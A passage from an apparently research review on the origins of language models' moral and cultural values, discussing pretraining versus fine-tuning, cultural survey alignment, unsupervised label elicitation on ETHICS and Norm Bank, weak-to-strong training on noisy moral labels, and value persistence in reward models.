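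The researchers reasoned that Danish prompts should bring out Danish values if a model's culture comes from its pretraining text, and American values if it comes from later training, which is mostly in English. The results were split, so they don't settle which stage the culture comes from. Greater skill in a language went with a better cultural match in all four languages for Google's models, but only in English for OpenAI's.

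Researchers have also studied whether models are closest to populations that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, ranked countries by how closely their survey answers matched each model's. They then used Kendall rank correlations to compare this ranking with the countries' rankings on each of the five traits.

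| Trait | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Industrialized | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.42 means the more democratic of two countries is closer to the model about 71% of the time. The richer country is closer less than 60% of the time. BLOOM, trained on 46 languages, has the weakest Western lean, which is some evidence that the mix of pretraining text matters. But the models differ in many other ways, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been through assistant training.

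A Western lean isn't always a fault. GPT-3.5 answered that a man is never justified in beating his wife, as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Zhou and colleagues also had a panel of three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, check all five models' answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. By majority vote, the panel flagged 15.6% of BLOOM's answers and 11.9% of GPT-4's. Both models helped judge their own answers, so the comparison between them is not fully independent.

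Fine-tuning can move a model's answers towards those of a particular population, but it may also change its answers about other populations. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to rate, from 1 to 10, how important God was to people of a given country, sex, age and education. They then fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on the five groups it represented worst, all of them American, using those groups' most common answers to other survey questions and excluding questions about religion. Bielik's error on the five groups fell by 16.8%, but its error on Chinese groups rose by 50.2%, because the training had raised its ratings for nearly everyone. Fine-tuning Qwen in the same way on five Chinese groups increased its error on four of them.

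A modest set of labels shifted an answer that the labels didn't cover. Anyone who tries to correct a student's cultural default may therefore just replace it with another.

### Does the prompt matter more than the culture?

All of these results depend on a model's answers reflecting something more stable than how the question is asked. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading chat models. Using 180 survey questions, they changed only the order of the options, or whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

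They also revisited a finding that GPT-4o values people's lives differently depending on their nationality. GPT-4o favoured some countries when forced to choose, but when they added a "no preference" option, it picked that option for every pair.

Naming a country didn't make the models answer like its people either. With one prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With an optimised prompt, they were 1.94 times as far. Some of this distance is unavoidable because the human figures are national averages, and even a real resident who has to pick one of four options will be some way from the average.

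The objection considerably weakens this evidence. Johnson and colleagues' summaries were not a controlled measurement. Even the finding that pretrained models answer differently in different languages becomes less certain, because translation also changes the wording. Khan and colleagues tested only chat models, but there is no reason to expect base models to be more consistent. The base models that Osman and colleagues tested often changed their political answers when the question was reworded.

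Unreliable answers also make poor matches hard to interpret, because noise lowers correlations. In Rystrøm and colleagues' study, real populations had self-consistency scores of 0.66 to 0.84, and the models' were lower. If a model's self-consistency were 0.3 and the survey's 0.75, the correlation between them could be at most about

$$\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.75} \approx 0.47$$

even if the underlying values were identical. The best match in the study was around 0.4. A low correlation with a country's survey answers is therefore weak evidence that a model has failed to learn that country's values.

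Comparisons that keep the prompt fixed are more reliable. Czolgowski and Iyasele used the same prompt before and after fine-tuning, so the shift they found is probably real for that question. Their baseline is less convincing because Gemma answered 7 for almost all 63 groups, which may reflect how it uses ten-point scales more than any view of religion. All 25 correlations in the table are positive, which supports the WEIRD lean, but they come from a single prompt template, and another might weaken the result.

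Researchers have tried to prevent neutral answers by forcing a choice. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces direct questions with dilemmas that have two possible responses, such as a workplace policy on religion. Khan and colleagues' result suggests that a forced choice can create a preference that the model wouldn't otherwise express. A forced choice is still the right test for the hypothesis, because a student on a moral benchmark usually has to answer "wrong" or "not wrong", and even a slight preference will affect its score.

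### Many cultures and one default

It may be a mistake to look for the one culture that a base model has. Pretraining rewards a model for working out who is likely to be writing and continuing accordingly. One way to express this is as a weighted average over kinds of writer:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, setting}) = \sum_c w_c(\text{setting})\; P_c(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

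Here *P*<sub>c</sub> is the way writers of kind *c* answer, and *w*<sub>c</sub> is the weight the model gives them in a given setting (a language and prompt format). The default is what the weights produce when the prompt doesn't specify a writer.

Suppose 80% of one group of writers would excuse the kind lie about the scarf, and 30% of another group would. If the prompt gives the first group a weight of 0.9, the model gives "fine" a probability of 0.75. If the weight is 0.2, the probability is 0.40, and "wrong" becomes the most likely answer. The model's estimates for each group are the same in both cases.

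This would explain why small changes in setting have large effects. Johnson and colleagues found that GPT-3's summaries of a United Nations text on women's rights leaned against abortion, whereas the base Llama model's output in Tam's example described abortion access as a right. These are different models, but a single model could well produce both positions under different prompts.

The fine-tuning experiments in *The Echoes of Multilinguality* also fit this account. Choenni and colleagues trained the smallest mT5 on 2,000 sentences at a time, in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian, and then repeated the survey items in 13 languages. The model only had to predict missing text, with no moral labels. Training changed 7% to 35% of its answers when the text came from Wikipedia or, in a separate test, English news articles, and 9% to 43% when it came from the Bible or the Quran.

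The fine-tuning language had little effect on how many answers changed. Only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four languages. The language had more effect on the direction of the changes. With Bible text, for example, Farsi shifted answers in many of the test languages differently than the other three fine-tuning languages did. Very few of the most influential training sentences were translations of one another, so the researchers doubt that the content of the text was the main cause. Many of the answers may have been close to even, so almost any training could change them.

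The weighted average predicts the effect of prompt language less well. A prompt in a country's own language should give more weight to writers from that country and bring the answers closer to the survey there. In these experiments the match was poor to begin with, and fine-tuning in other languages usually made it worse. The figures show the change in correlation with the home country's survey answers.

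| Language and country | After Bible text | After Quran text |
|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | +0.11 | +0.18 |
| Urdu, Pakistan | −0.11 | −0.08 |
| Serbian, Serbia | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | −0.14 | −0.15 |

Training on one language at a time also made the answers in different languages more alike, while training on all four together preserved more of the differences. If larger models behave the same way, fine-tuning a student on English moral labels could give it the same default values in every language.

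The mT5 models are small and old, and defaults may be harder to change in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. But if training on 2,000 sentences with no moral labels can change a default, experimenters who want to detect reversion can't treat the values prevalent on the web as a fixed default. They have to measure the student's default in the language and format of the labels, preferably also after training it on neutral text in that format.

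### Three majorities

"Majority values" can refer to the majority of web text, of the world's people or of a benchmark's annotators.

Majorities in web text are weighted by how much each person posts, so people who never post aren't counted. Developers then change the mix of text they train on. Johnson and colleagues report that English made up about 45% of a large web archive in 2021 but 93% of GPT-3's training text. Only about 5% of people speak English as their first language, and around half the world was online at the time.

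Surveys come closer to reflecting the views of most of the world's people, but only if the answers are weighted by population. The latest wave of the World Values Survey interviewed about 1,200 people in Slovakia and 3,000 in China. Pooling their answers without weights would give each Slovak roughly a hundred times the influence of each Chinese person.

A benchmark's annotators are a much smaller group and may resemble neither. Johnson and colleagues mention an OpenAI project in which 77% of the people who evaluated a model's answers were aged 25 to 44, and 74% were white.

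These majorities probably differ on abortion. The WVS asks people to rate it from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and 61.8% of Americans chose a number from 1 to 5, though some may have meant 5 as the middle. A worldwide sample would probably be more disapproving, since opinion in many populous countries is stricter than in the United States. Web text may well lean toward approval. The nearest available figure is from the document counts in the previous section, where texts in The Pile supported minority rights and gender equality by about three to one. A group of fairly young, English-speaking annotators might also be more permissive than the survey respondents.

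When a label can only be "wrong" or "not wrong", at least two of the three majorities (on the web, among the annotators and in the world's population) must agree. If the web and the annotators agree, a student model that falls back on its pretraining values will score well, even if most of the world's people would reject its answer. If the annotators and the world agree with each other but not with the web, falling back on those values will lower the student's score.

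## What happens when moral labels are weak or absent?

Nobody appears to have trained a strong student on moral labels with a controlled amount of error and then recorded which values it shows, so the evidence is indirect.

Two studies each address part of this question. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (2022) compares two ways of finding and removing unreliable annotations from tweets that people had labeled for moral themes. Its aim was a more accurate classifier, so it does not show what a model falls back on when the noise stays in. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a weak supervisor's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the student only on the labels that look trustworthy. In world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, these students matched and sometimes beat students trained on reference labels. But before the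 predictor can be trained, someone has to decide which labels are correct, and on a moral question that would probably mean consulting the annotators' majority.

The remaining evidence comes from experiments without labels and from weak-to-strong studies that happen to include moral data. Most of it relies on two datasets, ETHICS and the Commonsense Norm Bank, so how we should interpret it depends on what their labels record.

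### How people made the labels

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. Crowd workers in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote most of them. Other workers then relabelled each one, and the researchers dropped examples on which too few labellers agreed.

| Set | What the model judges | Agreement required |
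|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty attached to a role, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a character trait fits a person's behaviour | 3 of 3 workers |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it | Majority of 7 workers |
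| Commonsense, short | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 4 of 5 workers |
| Commonsense, long | The same, for stories of up to six paragraphs | 95% of at least 100 Reddit votes |

The long stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers counted the upvotes on each comment as votes for its verdict.

Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately kept hard cases out of ETHICS. They avoided asking workers about divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and they discarded Reddit posts that were highly political or sexual. If a scenario split opinion evenly, five people would still meet the four-in-five rule 37.5% of the time by chance, but most examples were meant to be uncontroversial from the start. When workers in India relabelled the short commonsense test items, their majority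 verdict matched the existing label 93.9% of the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms. ETHICS is therefore poorly suited to separating reversion from imitation.

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) combined 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments from existing datasets into Norm Bank, which they present as a description of what people think. They used it to train Delphi, a model that judges everyday situations such as ignoring a friend's phone call. Norm Bank includes the short commonsense portion of ETHICS, so the two benchmarks overlap.

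*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, traces all the source datasets at least partly to Reddit and reports that the annotators, where their demographics are known, were overwhelmingly white and living in the United States. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that 77% of the annotators for Moral Stories, one of the sources, were white and 89% had some college education.

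Some of the labels are explicitly about public opinion. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), workers rated actions on a scale whose midpoint means normal or "generally expected by society". They also estimated what portion of people would agree with each judgment. Other labels record manners as much as morals. For *Scruples* (2020), five workers judged which of two actions was less ethical. In one case, all five judged asking a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library less ethical than putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

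### Moral judgments with no supervisor

Alizadeh and colleagues studied the extreme case where the model gets no moral labels from anyone. They used Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that predict one another well according to the model. They applied it to the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They tested on 2,024 items from Norm Bank and 1,024 from each of four ETHICS sets, leaving out virtue ethics.

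On Norm Bank with a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored only slightly above chance and the 70B version scored about 75%. With ICM, all four models scored at least 81% and beat their chat versions, even when the chat versions' prompts included many labelled examples.

The ETHICS results were much less even. Chance is 50% throughout.

| ETHICS set | Base model | Plain prompt | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
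| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 8B | about 58% | 80% |
| Deontology and justice | Llama 3.1 70B | under 80% | 94% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |

These figures undercut Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that models trained on web text lack a moral sense and need explicit teaching. They based it on GPT-3, which judged 60.2% of Norm Bank items correctly, against 92.8% for Delphi. The newer base models also did poorly when simply asked, but they did well once a search had found labels that fitted together. For these models at least, the scores were low largely because simply asking didn't elicit what they had already learned in pretraining.

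Alizadeh and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on their own ICM labels. The results matched fine-tuning on human labels for most of the ETHICS tasks, and slightly exceeded it on Norm Bank for three of the four models. This would be strong evidence that human labels add little if both methods started from the same models, but they may not have. According to the description of the baselines, the human labels were used to fine-tune chat models, and the ICM labels to fine-tune base models. Chat training might have made the baseline models better at these tasks before fine-tuning, or harder to change.

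A larger experiment in the preprint had a less impressive result. The researchers trained a first reward model on 4,000 ICM labels, used it to label the rest of about 199,000 Norm Bank examples, and trained a final reward model on the resulting dataset. The final model's accuracy on test items was 71.3% to 75.4%, which they describe as close to that of a reward model trained on human labels. The conference version of the paper omits this experiment.

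### The same rights for every group

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested whether models affirm rights equally for different people, using a test from the Delphi project. It combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Base models got 11.97% of them wrong and chat models got 9.85% wrong. With ICM, the error rate fell to 4.1%.

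Some of the original failures may not have reflected prejudice. For example, one sentence says that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own. A model that marks it false could be accurately describing life in North Korea. All the models did considerably better when the sentences said that people *should* have the right.

ICM would also tend to make the answers more uniform whatever the model's attitudes were. It labels each sentence in light of the others, and here each right appears in 213 nearly identical sentences. If the model affirms a right for most groups, "affirm" becomes the most predictable label for the remaining groups too. If the model had usually denied the right, the search would presumably have spread the denial just as efficiently. The drop to 4.1% therefore indicates that affirming rights is the dominant answer in these models. This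 is informative about their defaults but is weaker evidence that ICM removes bias.

The gains were smallest for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. People often argue about these subjects online, so the model's default may be less definite there.

### Competence, opinion or memory?

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that base models have latent moral reasoning abilities. The models clearly have something useful, since the method used no external labels and the result held for three model families. It is probably more than a store of opinions. One justice item, for example, is the claim that a person deserves a new car from their boss for cleaning her house every day. Few people can have debated that exact claim online, so a model that judges it correctly has to generalise from other cases.

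The model may still be generalising majority opinion, since a perfect predictor of the annotators' verdicts would get a perfect score. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly describe the task as predicting widespread moral judgments. Their prompt for testing GPT-3 on justice and deontology included the question, "Would most people believe this reasonable or unreasonable to say?" To distinguish moral competence from skill at predicting opinion, researchers would need items on which the majority is wrong by some independent standard, and neither benchmark identifies such items.

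The choice between these two readings matters little to the hypothesis on uncontroversial questions. Reversion requires only that the model has a definite default that resembles majority opinion, and it has one under either reading. The defaults would differ on contested questions, where a competent judge might side with the minority.

A more damaging possibility is that the models memorized the benchmarks. ETHICS has been on the public web since 2020, before developers trained any of the four models, and the Reddit threads behind its long stories were public earlier still. Alizadeh and colleagues report no check for benchmark text in the pretraining data. OLMo 2's developers publish its training data, so someone could run that check for at least that model.

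It is unclear from the scores whether the models had memorised the labels. A model that had memorised them might be expected to score above 65% from a plain prompt. However, a base model recalls text most easily when the prompt resembles its training text, and ICM's prompts are long lists of labelled benchmark items, rather like the dataset files. Mistral's 96% on commonsense items is also very high, above both the 93.9% agreement of the Indian annotators and the 90.4% that the best model of 2020 scored on the ordinary test set after training on the correct labels. Newer models are far more capable, so this doesn't establish that Mistral had seen the answers, but a fresh set of scenarios would be a fairer test.

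The weak utilitarian results may not count against memorisation, even though that set has been public for just as long. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) mentions that the set's situations come in a fixed order, which the researchers had to shuffle. The correct answer seems to be given by which situation comes first, so a model could remember the text of both and still have no "true" or "false" to recall.

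On present evidence, the safest reading of the commonsense results is that the models absorbed majority opinion during pretraining. This reading doesn't assume that the models have moral insight, and it would hold even if some of the items had leaked into the pretraining data, though memorization could still have inflated the results.

### Why one framework lags behind

For the utilitarian items, workers ranked situations by how pleasant they would be for the one person in them, as a typical American would see it. For example, eating a sour apple is more pleasant than eating a laundry detergent pod. Judging this doesn't require adding up other people's welfare, so the items do not fit the explanation given by Alizadeh and colleagues, who attribute the low utilitarian scores to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for many people.

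The wording of the prompt may have contributed. In the example that Alizadeh and colleagues give, the question is which statement is "more useful", but the claim that follows is about which is "more pleasant". Both statements describe an afternoon of hide and seek with a younger brother. In one he giggles whenever he is found, and in the other he gets tired enough to nap without whining. The giggling sounds more pleasant and the nap more useful, so a small model could easily apply the wrong standard.

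People also agree less about pleasantness. A utilitarian comparison needed the support of only four of seven workers (57%), while a justice item needed 80%. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart of the benchmark, lists what appear to be rater agreement scores of 0.18 for utilitarian items and between 0.59 and 0.78 for the other categories.

Noisy labels can't be the whole explanation. ALBERT, a model from 2020, reached 81.9% on the ordinary utilitarian test set after training on human labels (67.4% on a harder version), and Llama 3.1 70B reached 82% with ICM. The ranking can be learned, but the smaller models did not apply it without being taught. Wen and colleagues found a similar failure when they tested ICM on a private preference for poems about the sun, where it did no better than guessing. The failure here is only partial, and it is less severe in a larger model.

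If the hypothesis is right, this unevenness should make reversion strongest on commonsense items. When moral labels are too weak to teach anything, a student should still have a definite answer about everyday wrongdoing, but a much less definite one about which scenario is more pleasant. On utilitarian items, a small student trained on weak labels should therefore either copy its supervisor or drift towards chance.

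Even the commonsense scores are probably a best case. Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks overstate how well methods of this kind work because the intended concept is the most salient one, the two labels are about equally common, and every item has a definite answer. ETHICS was designed to have clear answers, and its commonsense set is roughly balanced between right and wrong, whereas most everyday actions are blameless. When Canavan and colleagues tested methods on spotting malicious computer commands, with 99% of the unlabelled training examples safe, no method that learned from those examples exceeded 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Their tests included a related method that needs less compute, but not ICM itself, so we don't know how well ICM would work on realistic moral data.

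### Students trained on weak moral labels

Studies that do give the student weak labels provide little evidence about its values. Burns and colleagues' anonymised plots include four ETHICS sets (justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism) but omit commonsense morality, on which base models had the clearest default.

EleutherAI found scores above 0.999 on three of the ETHICS sets, on the same ranking scale from 0.5 to 1, but these scores are unlikely to reflect moral understanding. In 2020, the best model trained on correct labels got all four items in a group of related justice items right 59.9% of the time, or about 88% per item if the errors were independent. A supervisor with half a billion parameters that makes almost no mistakes has more likely found a shortcut. One possible shortcut is the fixed order of the utilitarian situations, if the conversion to yes-or-no questions preserved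 it, but this is a guess and would explain only one of the three sets.

On the fourth set, the student outperformed its supervisor, as it did on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. EleutherAI's standard setup included the confidence loss, which rewards a student for sticking to its own predictions. The gain could therefore reflect either a return to pretraining values or better judgment, and nobody compared the student's answers with those it gave before training.

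*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) used tasks closer to developers' practical concerns, though with very small models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 generation. In the safety task, a model had to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling model 0.863, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.18. The researchers had too few safe requests and used ChatGPT to write more, so the student might have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style as well as unsafe requests.

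They also tried to clean up the labels by training several supervisors on different samples of the data and combining their labels by voting. The supervisor's score rose to 0.731 and the student's to 0.754, leaving PGR at 0.17. Voting removes errors that differ between supervisors but keeps the ones they share. The tiny improvement suggests that most of the errors were shared, and that the student did not avoid them by falling back on better values from pretraining.

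In the toxicity task, the models continued passages of web text, and lower scores meant less toxic continuations. The supervisor averaged 0.259, the student 0.222 and the ceiling model 0.200. The paper's formula gives a PGR of 0.63, but the paper reports 0.373, which is the share of the gap that remained. The student wrote less toxic text than its supervisor, but Ye and colleagues do not report how toxic its writing was before training. Models of that period often produced toxic text from innocent openings, so falling back on web text could well have made the student more toxic.

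The remaining experiment, Guo and Yang's, is the only one of these that reports accuracies for a named set of moral judgments. Their student's 60.5% on commonsense items seems even stranger given the ICM results, in which a closely related model reached 86% without any labels, about equal to Guo and Yang's ceiling. The two studies used different samples and slightly different models, but the 25-point gap is too large for those differences alone to explain.

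If the student had fallen back on the moral concept that ICM brings out, it should have scored about 86%. It scored below even the 65% that the related model got from a plain prompt. The most natural explanation is that the weak labels disrupted judgments the model could already make, and that pretraining did not protect it from them in this case.

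## How much value training does it take to overrule the base model?

Pretraining did not protect Guo and Yang's student from its weak labels. In other experiments with more ordinary labels, however, differences between models persisted through much further training. Those experiments bear on the hypothesis's first claim, that the student stays near its prior, but they vary the amount or content of the training data, and almost none vary its noise.

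### Freedom and love

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied reward models, which give a reply a score instead of writing one. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model and train it on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a reply that a rater preferred and a reply that the rater rejected. If two replies score *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>, the model's probability that a rater prefers A is

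$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of about 88%. Training raises this probability for the replies that raters preferred. Developers then use the scores to train chat models, which can pick up the reward model's values.

The researchers examined a reward model's values with exhaustive token search. They gave it a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, they had noticed that two reward models from one developer gave their highest scores to different answers, even though both were trained on the same preference pairs. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

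A broader test covered ten leading reward models. The models scored nouns from a dictionary that psychologists had validated for agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship). The test used 54 wordings of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal is good evidence that the rankings reflect values, because if the models were just scoring familiar words higher, those words would rank higher on both kinds of question.

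The top-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words for both groups of models, but the gap was larger for Gemma-based ones. On average, the top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. The preference for words about care reversed as expected, but words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same ordering under both questions, so familiarity may explain those results.

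Christian and colleagues then looked for the source of the difference. They measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 of the nouns, and found the same split in the instruction-tuned versions and in the versions with pretraining only. This is the step that connects the reward models' values to pretraining, and it rests on one pair of small models. For larger models, they compared only instruction-tuned versions, scoring each token by

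$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

where *p* is Gemma's probability for the token and *q* is Llama's. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and Llama gives it 0.5 (invented figures), the score is 0.48. A token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million scores almost zero, although Llama is a thousand times likelier to produce it. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

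This kind of inheritance supports the first claim but complicates the second. Both model families learned from large amounts of web text, so if their defaults differ, those defaults can't simply be the values of the web. Christian and colleagues did not examine the pretraining data, and the cause of the difference is unknown.

### How many preference pairs?

The researchers also trained reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using the same settings for both. On about 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset, the gap between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed and stabilised about a third of the way through training. The gap narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

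The researchers also trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The gap shrank as the data increased, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. A reward model built on Qwen favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the Llama-based model persisted even at 106,000 pairs. Llama and Gemma reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also kept a striking gap. That team's training method deliberately preserved the original model's ability to write text, which may have preserved its values too.

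Only labels on which the rival values disagree can shift the odds between them, as in the Bayesian label count, so 100,000 should not be read as the number of labels needed to change a value. Nobody counted how many pairs favoured freedom over love or the reverse. If one pair in a thousand did, the relevant number would be about 100. When the gap closes, the two models agree with each other, but both could still differ from the raters.

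The design may also have helped the original values persist. Christian and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, so some of the values present before their training may have come from the developers' own fine-tuning. They also used low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. They varied the number of labels but not how noisy the labels were, so the experiment can't show whether noisier labels would have preserved more of the original values.

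### Stances that change early

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Value Drifts*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, to reproduce example replies. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o estimated whether each reply supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic.

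The models' stances changed quickly, in a direction that depended on the training examples. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions and replies, left the probability of a neutral reply almost unchanged and raised that of a supportive reply by 0.15. Among the examples relevant to the questions, 72.3% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset's creators had set out to teach political positions.

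However, a model could learn from WildChat to answer political questions with a balanced summary and still show its earlier political leaning on a benchmark that makes it choose a position.

The researchers then trained on preference pairs, using three common methods. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains the model to earn high scores from a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive reply changed after training on UltraFeedback, a popular set of preference pairs.

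| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal. That fits most of the table, but the shifts on climate change under PPO and SimPO are larger than Alpaca's 0.15 increase in support on immigration.

Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected replies in standard datasets usually take similar stances and differ mainly in style. To test this, they wrote 9,453 pairs in which one reply supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO had a large effect with these pairs. When they favoured supportive replies on immigration, the smaller Llama model's probability of support rose by 0.53. When they favoured opposition, which the model had seldom expressed after supervised fine-tuning, the model shifted only partway towards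 it. PPO hardly changed the model in either case, probably because it penalises change.

So the same number of clean labels had more effect when they agreed with the model's existing lean. A student that falls back on its pretraining values would show the same asymmetry, but here the lean came at least partly from supervised fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind has reported a similar split between the effects of training stages in much larger models. Its interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, and they scored much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. The team credits the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but this comparison can't separate their effects. The team also warns against assuming that other model families work the same way.

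### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies mostly don't conflict. Both found that ordinary preference pairs do fairly little to change values a model already has. They also made different comparisons, since Christian and colleagues compared two models with each other, while Bhatia and colleagues compared each model with an earlier version of itself. If one model's support for a policy falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and another's from 0.5 to 0.2, both have changed a great deal, but the gap between them is still 0.1.

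The findings on supervised fine-tuning are in some tension. A stance on immigration changed within a tenth of a training run, but the difference over freedom and love was present both before and after the developers' own instruction tuning. The most likely reason is the content of the training examples. WildChat contains replies to political questions, and each reply shows a stance, while few ordinary demonstrations would show whether freedom is better than love.

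A student trained on moral labels is closer to the first case, because every label is a moral judgment. If the labels are clean and cover the disputed question, the supervisor should be able to overrule the student's default without a huge dataset.

In their fictional world of ship dispatchers, Baines and colleagues trained models on between 1 million and 1 billion tokens of documents about one motive or the other, and varied how many of the later fine-tuning examples contradicted that motive. The mix of fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than the quantity of documents.

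Another of their mixtures closely resembles noisy labelling. In 80% of the examples, both motives led to the same choice. In 10% the correct answer followed the charter, and in the other 10% it followed price. The labels on the disputed cases were therefore split evenly, as random labels would be. A learner choosing between only those two rules would get no net evidence from these labels and should keep its earlier motive. Instead, both motives weakened. The models may have learned a third rule, that either choice is acceptable. This is evidence against a simple version of the first claim. However, the models had only recently acquired these motives from synthetic documents, and moral values learned throughout pretraining may be harder to weaken.

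### What persists from the starting model

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied a problem much like the grandmother's scarf. Someone has baked a cake and asks a friend how it tastes. The model learns how many stars the friend would privately give it, then picks what the friend would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers explained the choices with a model of polite speech from cognitive science, in which the value of a remark is

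$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}$$

The first term is higher when the listener can work out the speaker's true opinion, and the second when the remark makes the listener feel good. The third is higher when the speaker appears to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The weights ω are estimated from the choices.

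They trained a Qwen and a Llama model on two preference datasets with both DPO and PPO, for eight combinations. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions raised the weight on informing the listener more than the one that emphasises harmlessness. But the Qwen model gave more weight to informing than the Llama model throughout, and the two did not converge. A partial exception was the balance that the speaker tries to project, which ended up at a similar value in all four PPO combinations.

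Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the lasting difference could come from their developers' fine-tuning, from pretraining or from both. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two more cleanly, though they studied cognitive biases rather than morals. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated this with three random seeds and scored the resulting models on 32 biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The models' bias patterns grouped better by pretrained model than by instruction data.

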